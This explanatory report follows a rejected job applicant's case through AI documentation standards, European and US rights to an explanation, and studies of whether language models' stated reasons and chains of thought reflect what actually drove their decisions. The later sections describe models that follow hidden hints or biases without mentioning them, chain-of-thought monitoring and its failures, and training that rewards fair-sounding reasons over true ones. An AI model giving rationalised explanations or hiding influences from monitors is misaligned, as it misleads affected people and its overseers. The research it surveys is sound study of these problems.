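- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
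- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

"Limited experience of leading a team" satisfies the first principle, which does not require a reason to be correct, and most applicants would understand it. It satisfies the third only if her experience affected the score in the way the sentence implies. The third principle is close to what this report means by faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues distinguished it from the accuracy of the decision. Under the fourth principle, a product that had received only two of the three pages of her CV should have declined to score it.

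The 2021 principles contain no requirements and no way to test whether an explanation is accurate; researchers were still developing measures of accuracy. The 2026 draft has requirements that an assessor can check, but they apply to a document about a model. NIST has moved from a question that directly concerns the applicant to one that a standards committee can settle more easily. Industry had some influence on this choice. Amironesei and Dunietz report that stakeholders, most notably from industry, expected standard documentation to take less time, effort and expertise to write and use.

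### Why the draft stops at the model

Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters. In a note to reviewers, they acknowledge that developers typically ship or serve a model with other components, such as classifiers that screen its output. They exclude these components because they have found no principled way to include some and not others. If the standard covered the screening classifier, it would be difficult to leave out the prompt, the retrieval software or the text extractor, and the standard would then have to cover entire systems. They also think there is too little literature on documenting systems to base a standard on, and they invite reviewers to suggest a better boundary.

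*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top. The draft's definition excludes such classifiers, so one set of model documentation would cover both products. Yet a biologist might get an answer from one and a refusal from the other, and the documentation would not explain the difference. In the recruitment product, the missing page and the company's prompt are also outside the model, so even a perfect document about the model would mention neither.

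The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, and the US Chamber of Commerce both commented on the September 2025 outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT welcomed the effort to increase transparency and accountability but urged NIST to include clearer guidance on documenting systems, on putting documentation into practice and on data governance. The July 2026 draft has a good deal of advice on practice, but NIST kept its original scope on systems.

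The difficulty of drawing a perfect boundary is a weak reason for NIST to draw none, although its caution is understandable because a standard can keep a bad template in use for years. NIST could require a developer or product company to list the components that process the input or output, and to state who maintains each one and whether it has separate documentation. For the recruitment product, the list would contain the extractor, the retrieval software, the prompt and the model. NIST could build on ETSI's TS 104 224, which already requires a description of a system's main data flows and processing steps.

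### From NIST to an international standard

NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September 2026, a deadline also announced in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). To turn the draft into a published standard, NIST plans to revise it and submit it to INCITS/AI, the American national committee, which then has to propose it to SC 42 as a new project. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, the national bodies can make any changes they agree on. NIST expects to take part as "just one voice among many" and does not intend to maintain its own version.

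The project is meant to save time at the start of the standards process. NIST reports that stakeholders wanted AI standards sooner and wanted a wider range of people to contribute, and that these aims are especially hard to achieve together. NIST collects opinions from people who would never join a standards committee, then gives the committee a nearly complete text. The first draft appeared 16 months after the project's announcement in March 2025. If SC 42 accepted the project in the spring of 2027, the new 36-month limit would run until the spring of 2030, by which time the model that scored the applicant will probably no longer be in use.

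A second zero draft covers the testing and evaluation of AI. NIST intends it as a general framework that will not focus on specific methods, so, like the first draft, it does not set out a method for testing explanations.

### ISO/IEC 12792 and the EU form

SC 42 would have to fit the NIST text around ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), a standard it has already prepared. This taxonomy of transparency information relates each element to the purposes of different stakeholders. Unlike the NIST draft, it covers systems. ISO/IEC 12792 could supply the vocabulary, and the NIST template could specify what to write about the model. Amironesei and Dunietz have reserved an annex for the relationship with other ISO/IEC standards, but in the July draft the annex contains only a note that it is under consideration.

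The EU already has a form that developers use, called the Model Documentation Form. It is part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's documentation duties are legally binding. The form covers a model's properties, distribution, licences, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. It also marks which items may go to the EU's AI Office, to national authorities, or to companies that build the model into their own products. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the code scored slightly higher on their index than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

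| Document | Subject | Main readers | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | Datasets and models | The public | Voluntary; one required field in the base template for models |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | AI systems, with their models and data | Anyone with a stake in the system | Voluntary |
| EU Model Documentation Form | General-purpose models | AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model | Voluntary form for meeting legal duties |

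A document's intended readers affect how much a developer will disclose. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to omit proprietary information from public documents and expect these to be less thorough than documents for regulators or customers. The EU form can cover more because its answers are not automatically public. The recruitment company could use the form to learn about the model's capabilities and limitations, which may help the company write better instructions. The form is not intended for the applicant, although the code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the information.

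The form has an item called "Decision rationale", where the developer describes how and why it made the main design choices in training the model. The form has no corresponding item for the decisions that people later make with the model's help.

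## The legal right to an explanation and what it leaves unspecified

In Europe, the rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation, though not a model card. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation after certain automated decisions, and the AI Act adds a second such right. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s.

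### A phone contract at €10 a month

The leading judgment on the GDPR right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the check. The agency objected that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had, but it lost in 2019.

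The credit-scoring company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, although she had lost the contract because a credit check found the opposite.

The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said that the agency had to give her at least her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

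The Viennese court then referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The most important for language models, question 3(a), was whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine whether the decision was actually based on it.

### What the Court said a person must be told

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, they can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU read Article 15 as giving people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result, reasoning that they cannot properly contest a decision without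 understanding the reasons for it.

The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release is not binding.

Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this, because neither is concise and intelligible. Sending the applicant a language model's billions of parameters would also fail, but the system's complexity does not justify sending nothing. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

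The court answered question 3(a) together with two others, without a plain yes or no. It said that checking whether the personal data are correct falls under a different part of Article 15. It also held that the agency must explain the gap between the good score it disclosed and the bad one behind the refusal. The words "actually applied" imply that a false explanation does not comply, so an ISO/IEC justification that did not influence the decision should not be enough. But the judgment gives CK no method of her own for detecting a false explanation. She noticed the problem only because a good score contradicted a refusal. The explanation "limited experience of leading a team" is consistent with 41st place, so nothing would alert the applicant if it were false.

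### Trade secrets

A controller that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian law that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

In the recruitment product, the most likely secret is the software company's prompt. A judge could read all of it and let the applicant see only the instruction on how to treat gaps in employment. The authority can also demand any information it needs for its tasks, so it has the legal power to check an explanation that the applicant cannot check.

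### The applicant's claim under the GDPR

The applicant ranked 41st seems to have a good claim against the employer. According to the recruitment product's log, the recruiter opened only the first ten applications, so nobody read hers. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it.

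Her claim to an explanation would be weaker if a manager had read all 120 applications and treated the scores as a rough guide. The decision would then not be "solely" automated, and the employer could argue that it owed her no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). It is debatable how much reading is enough, and an employer has some incentive to have someone skim the list.

If the claim succeeds, she should learn that the system used only two of the three pages of her CV, since the controller must make clear which data it used. She might also learn that her score would have been 58 without the career break. The Court's suggestion about varying the data suits language models because it only requires someone to rerun the product with changed data.

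The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them after the AI Act amendments became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. As the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, anyone may ask the deployer for an explanation if these conditions hold:

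- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment systems. Critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, is excluded.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The applicant would therefore ask the employer for an explanation, even if a manager had read her application. She could ask for less than under the GDPR. The employer owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act does not define "clear and meaningful" or specify whether the "main elements" include the reasons for her score.

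BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues for a broad reading of the phrase in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), saying that an explanation should cover the data used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome. It wants guidelines that encourage deployers to explain without waiting for a request and require them to give reasons for any refusal. BEUC bases much of this on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and says that Article 86 repeats the wording the Court interpreted. The wording is similar, but the GDPR refers to information about the "logic involved", while Article 86 refers to a system's "role", which an employer could describe without explaining its logic.

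Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. An essay from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The AI Act would matter to the applicant mainly if a human had taken a real part in rejecting her.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The 2026 amendments delayed much of the Act but left Article 86 unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so on a simple reading the applicant has had the right to an explanation since then.

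An employer could dispute the simple reading by arguing that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the delayed part of Chapter III. Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III applies, including every recruitment product now on sale, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. If the exemption covers Article 86, hardly anyone can use the right against a private employer before December 2027.

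The mismatch seems to be a by-product of the delay, because the original Act used August 2026 for all of these dates. Neither the amended text nor the Commission's page resolves it. The exemption could also last well beyond 2027, because a provider may keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The first dispute could well be about whether replacing the language model inside the product, or rewriting its prompt, is a significant change in design.

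### American credit notices

US credit law is much more specific about format. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must either send a statement of reasons automatically or tell the applicant that she may request one (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

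The regulation's appendix contains ten sample forms, four of which are for refusals and similar decisions. The first of these four has a checklist with entries such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and a space for other reasons. A lender that uses the four forms properly satisfies the requirement to state reasons, and it should add any of its usual reasons that the checklist lacks. The forms were still in force in August 2026, according to a copy of *Appendix C to Part 1002* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation.

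The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how lenders should choose the reasons they give. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered and include every principal one. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may, for example, compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed.

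Suppose this method applied to hiring and the employer had used the points formula from the first section. The applicant scored 4 for leading a team, 0 for a safety certificate and 12 for years in the trade. If those who narrowly made the shortlist averaged 12, 6 and 14, her shortfalls are 8, 6 and 2. The employer would tick "length of experience leading a team" and "no safety certificate". It would not have to explain how or why either factor counted against her.

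Because the format's wording is uniform, a regulator could count how often a lender ticks each reason for women and for men, which is much harder with free text. The rule against leaving out a principal reason also blocks the selective explanations that ISO/IEC TS 6254 permits. But the method depends on having points for each factor, and a language model assigns none. A lender could substitute Shapley values or results from rerunning the model, but these may rank the factors differently. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar, but without factor points there is nothing to compare them with.

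Regulation B covers only credit, so it does not require an American employer to tell the applicant anything. The table shows what the employer in the example might write under each set of rules if all of them applied.

| Rules | A reply that would arguably be enough |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | "Software ranked the applications and we interviewed the top ten. It used the first two pages of your CV. Without the career break, your score would have been 58 instead of 40." |
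| AI Act, Article 86 | "A language model scored each application against the job description. We interviewed the ten highest. You came 41st." |
| Regulation B, extended to hiring | "Gap in employment. Length of experience leading a team." |

The American reply is the shortest, yet it tells her more about the causes of her score than the one under Article 86.

### What bank supervisors make of language models

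Financial supervisors have a different reason to care about explanations, since a bank that does not understand its models may misjudge its risks. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of these guidelines do not mention explainability but imply it, for instance by requiring banks to document a model's logic and have independent staff assess whether it is sound.

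The paper is fairly pessimistic about explaining language models, partly because of their size and the randomness of their output. Firms may also never learn what data the developer used for training. A model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. Existing explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable, and there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that the guidelines require the closest scrutiny for the riskiest models, and that a model is riskier if nobody can explain it, so the need for explanations is greatest for the models that lack them.

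They propose that firms set explainability standards for each use and combine several explanation methods. Developers might have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs. Supervisors might then allow a model that falls somewhat short on explainability if its performance is clearly and significantly better. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic halts in extreme situations. If banks use such models to calculate the capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain risks or set a stricter minimum on the results.

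This bargain makes sense for a bank's own risks, because the bank eventually learns which loans failed. It works badly for hiring, because the employer never finds out how the 110 people it didn't interview would have performed, so it cannot easily show that the language model beats the points formula. The employer also gets the better shortlist, but the applicant loses the explanation. The proposals are addressed to financial authorities and would give her no rights.

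### How accurate, and who checks

The Court requires an explanation of what was "actually applied", and the CFPB requires an accurate description. Neither specifies how accurate an explanation has to be when a system's reasons can only be estimated. If tests showed that the recruitment product's stated reasons identified a real cause in 90% of cases, about 11 of the 110 rejected applicants would still receive a wrong explanation, and each of them has the same right to an explanation as the other 99. A standard could set a required average accuracy, but a court hearing one applicant's claim will want to know whether her own explanation was correct.

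Even the reply about the career break is less exact than it looks. If single scores vary as much as in the auditor's experiment with the missing page, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7 points. If removing the career break raises the score by 18 points on average, one pair of runs could easily show a gain of 12 or 24. The auditor averaged fifty runs of each version, but no rule requires the employer to run each version more than once, to say how many runs it did, or to test the career break at all. The employer could report only that more team leadership would have raised her score, which might be true.

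The Austrian expert's list of other people's scores would have worked reasonably well for checking a formula with a few factors. For the recruitment product, it would mean disclosing other applicants' CVs, which are hard to anonymise, and the applicant still could not infer the rule from 120 different CVs. An authority could have the product rerun instead, but only if someone had kept the full input and the developer still offered the same model. The right to an explanation does not itself require anyone to preserve the input or the model.

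### What the employer can get from its suppliers

The employer owes the explanation, but a software company built the product and another company built the model. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The guidelines in their review differ widely on how to handle this. American supervisors let banks that buy a model rely more on testing how sensitive it is to changes in its inputs. Japanese supervisors concede that a bank may have to work from the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every commercial language model.

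European law is less clear for the employer. Once it applies, Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers to give deployers information for interpreting a system's output. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaching it. But Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer, here the employer. The software company could get everything it needs to meet its own obligations while the employer still had no way to find out why one applicant scored 40. A careful employer would write access to that information into the purchase contract, with a right to have individual applications rerun on request and a deadline for the results.

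### The comparison with human reasons

A recruiter's reasons may be unfaithful too. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A manager put off by the applicant's career break might sincerely believe that he rejected her for lack of team experience. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demanding much more of machines is a double standard, because people can see so little of the processes behind human decisions.

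The comparison with a human manager is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a model's computation, since tribunals don't require one of the activity in a manager's brain. It is a weaker argument for accepting whatever explanation the product writes, because a tribunal can question the manager, compare his answers with his notes and emails, and count a lie against him. Questioning the model produces more text of uncertain origin. A biased manager also affects one employer's vacancies, whereas a language model with the same bias may give the applicant a lower rating at every firm that uses the product.

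Models are also easier to test than people. To measure racial discrimination in hiring, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had to send nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and their results, published in 2004, concerned employers in general. The software company can run its product on the same application with and without a career break, fifty times in a few minutes, whereas a manager would remember the first reading. It is therefore fair to expect evidence from the company that nobody could expect from a manager.

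## Reasons written by the model itself

The easiest evidence for the software company to offer the applicant is text from the model. In the recruitment product, the model already writes a one-sentence reason with every score. If the company switched to a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, the company could also read that writing, called the chain of thought. For the applicant who came 41st, this might be two pages in which the model goes through her jobs, compares them with the advertisement and considers several scores before choosing 40.

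Neither text is automatically a rationale as ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines it, because a rationale has to identify causes that affected the decision. If the model writes the reason after the score, it is continuing a text that already contains a CV and the number 40. "Limited experience of leading a team" is a plausible continuation even if something else lowered the score.

A chain of thought is a more plausible explanation of the score than reasons written afterwards, because it comes before the score. But the career break can still lower the score directly without being mentioned in the chain of thought. It can also affect the reasoning. For example, the model might call one year as a team leader "rather short" in a CV with a career break and "a solid start" in the same CV without one. The reasoning would then help lower the score without showing the reader that the career break had played a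 part.

### Changing one factor

Nobody can look up the true causes of a model's answer, so researchers introduce a cause themselves and check whether the model names it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with exam questions, and the same steps work for job applications:

1. Run the model on the original input and record its answer.
2. Change one factor, or add a hint that points to a particular answer, and run the model again.
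3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed in the expected direction.
4. Read the explanation in each of these cases and count how often it names the factor.

The result is a ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose explanation names the factor}}{\text{all changed answers}}$$

Suppose the software company takes 200 applications, adds a two-year career break to each and runs them again. Scores can change by any amount, so the company chooses to count a fall of ten points or more as a changed answer. Fifty scores fall that far. The written reason mentions the career break in ten of those fifty cases, which gives a faithfulness rate of 10/50, or 20%. The calculation excludes the other 150 applications because a reason that omits the break may be accurate if the break made little difference.

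Random variation complicates the count. If single scores have a standard deviation of four points, as in the auditor's experiment with the missing page, about eight of 200 scores would fall by at least ten points between two runs of the same application. Leaving out eight of the fifty cases to allow for this raises the rate to 10 of 42, or 24%. Averaging several runs of each version would remove most of this problem.

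The ratio also penalises only omissions, so a model that listed every line of the CV as a reason would score 100%. And the company can only test factors it has thought of.

### Experiments on choosing between people

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They added cues to prompts that pushed models towards certain answers, such as a statement attributing an answer to an authority. According to Young, the models followed these cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought. Those models are now only of historical interest, but later researchers have kept the test's design.

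In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character traits, but never gender.

To catch false mentions as well as omissions, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each fact $C$ in a question $x$. The first is the fact's causal effect, which measures how far the model's answers $Y$ shift when the fact changes from $c$ to some other value $c'$:

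$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $k$ is the number of alternative values, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The second number is how often the explanations imply that the fact mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the facts in the question, so a score of 1 means that the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects.

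In the earlier applicant example, the change in score can be used in place of the divergence. Removing the career break, the year of team leadership or the forklift licence from her full file changes the score by 18, 14 or 10 points respectively. Suppose that over 50 runs the reason never mentions the career break, always mentions team leadership and mentions the licence ten times. The correlation between the score changes (18, 14, 10) and the mention rates (0, 1, 0.2) is −0.19. Three facts are far too few for a stable figure, which is why Matton and colleagues pool information across questions.

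On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide, overlapping margins of error. One question asked which of two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, giving the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was no clearer, but GPT-4o often chose one of the men. Safety training had probably affected its answers, but its explanations left this out. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, which many people would consider worse, yet it had the highest score. Developers have since replaced all three models.

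Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a setting much closer to the recruitment product. They gave models real CVs with names that suggested a race and gender, and told them not to discriminate. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they found 63 CVs for which the decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of these cases.

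That still leaves factors nobody has thought of. For *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had a language model read 30 sample inputs and propose factors that might matter. They tested each factor on hundreds or thousands of applications for jobs, loans and university places. They listed a factor as a hidden bias if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Across seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, they found hidden effects of gender, race and less obvious factors. For example, QwQ-32B favoured job applicants with better Spanish.

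Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions.

Most of the hidden effects in hiring were between three and five points, too small to notice in a single shortlist. The 30% limit also leaves out some factors that the models usually don't mention. If a model mentioned the career break in 31% of flipped decisions, the break would not appear on the list, even though 69% of those applicants would receive an explanation without it. The limit excluded the factor in most of the remaining combinations of model and factor.

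### Hints in exam questions

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counting how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. According to Young, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both now superseded. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

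Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions and hints such as the opinion of a Stanford professor or a claim that the model had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. Models acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of the time when it was presented as their own earlier answer.

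DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its earlier result, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies probably judged acknowledgement differently. The choice of judge can greatly change the score. Young had two systems assess the same texts. One was a language model that decided whether the answer depended on the hint. The other accepted any text that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of language models. For the professor hint, the first gave a faithfulness rate of 53.9% and the second 97.3%, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either figure.

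There is no agreed way to settle such differences. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes the existing measures as proxies, because researchers have no record of the model's true reasoning to compare them with.

### Using explanations to predict the model

An explanation may be useful even if it omits some causes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. A second model, the predictor, sees one case with the first model's answer, and then a case that differs in one or two facts. It predicts the answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

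$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the share of correct predictions. This resembles "behavioural accuracy" in ISO/IEC TS 6254, but adds a comparison with how well people predict without the reasons. In the earlier example, people who read the product's reasons could tell which of two applicants had scored higher in 85 of 100 pairs. If they would have got 75 right without the reasons, the gain is 0.10/0.25, or 40%. If they would have got 84 right, the gain is only 0.01/0.16, or about 6%.

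Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including medical diagnoses and employees who might resign. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is good evidence that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outsider could not work out from the case alone. The models included GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, all of which have successors.

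However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men. Of GPT-5.2's explanations, 7.7% misled all five predictors. At that rate, about eight of the 110 rejected applicants would receive a similarly misleading reason.

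### Tasks that require written reasoning

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of these failures come from tasks that are too easy. If a model can reach its answer without a chain of thought, the text may be a rationalisation of an answer the model has already computed. Tasks that require a chain of thought force the model to write out the necessary steps, where a reader can check them.

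Adding up an applicant's experience from eight overlapping jobs is a task of this kind for many models. The chain of thought would show the dates and the sum. If the model had left out a job as a shift supervisor, for example, a reader could see that mistake and correct it without knowing everything else that affected the score.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, introduces a measure that suits this more modest aim. It defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor, either a person or another model, can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. That property may be why the model gave an answer, which steps it took or whether it cheated. A chain of thought could omit many influences and still be very informative about cheating. In earlier OpenAI experiments, monitors that read chains of thought reliably caught cheating on programming tasks.

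Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested Emmons's argument with a score that matches one of Guan's. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a certain answer when a factor is present, $p_0$ the probability when it is absent, and $\pi$ the share of those answers, with the factor present, whose chain of thought uses the factor. If $p_1$ is greater than $p_0$, then

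$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad M=\min\left(1,\frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

$R$ is the smallest share of the answers that the factor could have influenced, and $M$ is the share that mention the factor, $\pi$, divided by $R$. Suppose the recruitment product gives an applicant a score below 50 in 80 of 100 runs with a career break, and in 20 of 100 without it. $R$ is then (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 75%. If the chain of thought cites the break in 12 of the 80 low-scoring runs, $\pi$ is 15% and $M$ is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. $M$ accounts for random variation better than the simple ratio does.

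The researchers counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without one. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers, even where the chain of thought was necessary, but the model almost never cited it in its reasoning. A note about a query on thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24% and was cited just as rarely.

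They also added each of these facts after the model had finished its reasoning. This produced only 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, much as the career break could turn "a solid start" into "rather short". Bürger and colleagues still expect a factor to become visible if the model needs many consecutive steps to deal with it. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless, so the results may not carry over to commercial models trying to avoid detection.

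Emmons's argument therefore holds better for the steps of a calculation than for biases that influence it. The recruitment company could reasonably use a chain of thought to check whether the model added up the applicant's experience correctly. But it should not treat two pages without the words "career break" as evidence that the break made no difference. The test also cannot show whether the break mattered in her case, because it only estimates how often a factor matters over many runs.

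### Influences from retrieved documents

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message. The recruitment product also inserts the employer's past job descriptions, which can affect the score too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

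When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to do so. All 15 models recorded it less often if the preference came from a tool rather than a message, and less often if they had to infer it. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference.

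Gema and colleagues also calculate the share of all answers that follow a preference without recording the decision to do so. This share is $F(1-V)$, where $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those that record the decision. If $F$ is 50% and $V$ is 40%, the share is 30%.

If the employer asked for "an unbroken record of progression" in all its past job descriptions, the preference is explicit but comes from a retrieved document. If it only praised former managers who never took time off, the model also has to infer the preference. Chains of thought recorded hints least often when they were both implied and in a retrieved document. A company that tested its product only with hints in the applicant's text could therefore overestimate how faithful its explanations are.

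### Rewards for good-looking reasons

Training can make explanations less truthful even if nobody intends it. Suppose graders give the recruitment model one point for a sensible score and another for a reason that sounds fair. A reason about team experience earns the second point, but a reason about a career break does not, even if it is true, because it sounds discriminatory. The graders cannot see what caused the score, so the reward does not depend on it. After many rounds of training, the model cites team experience more often, but a career break may still lower scores as much as before.

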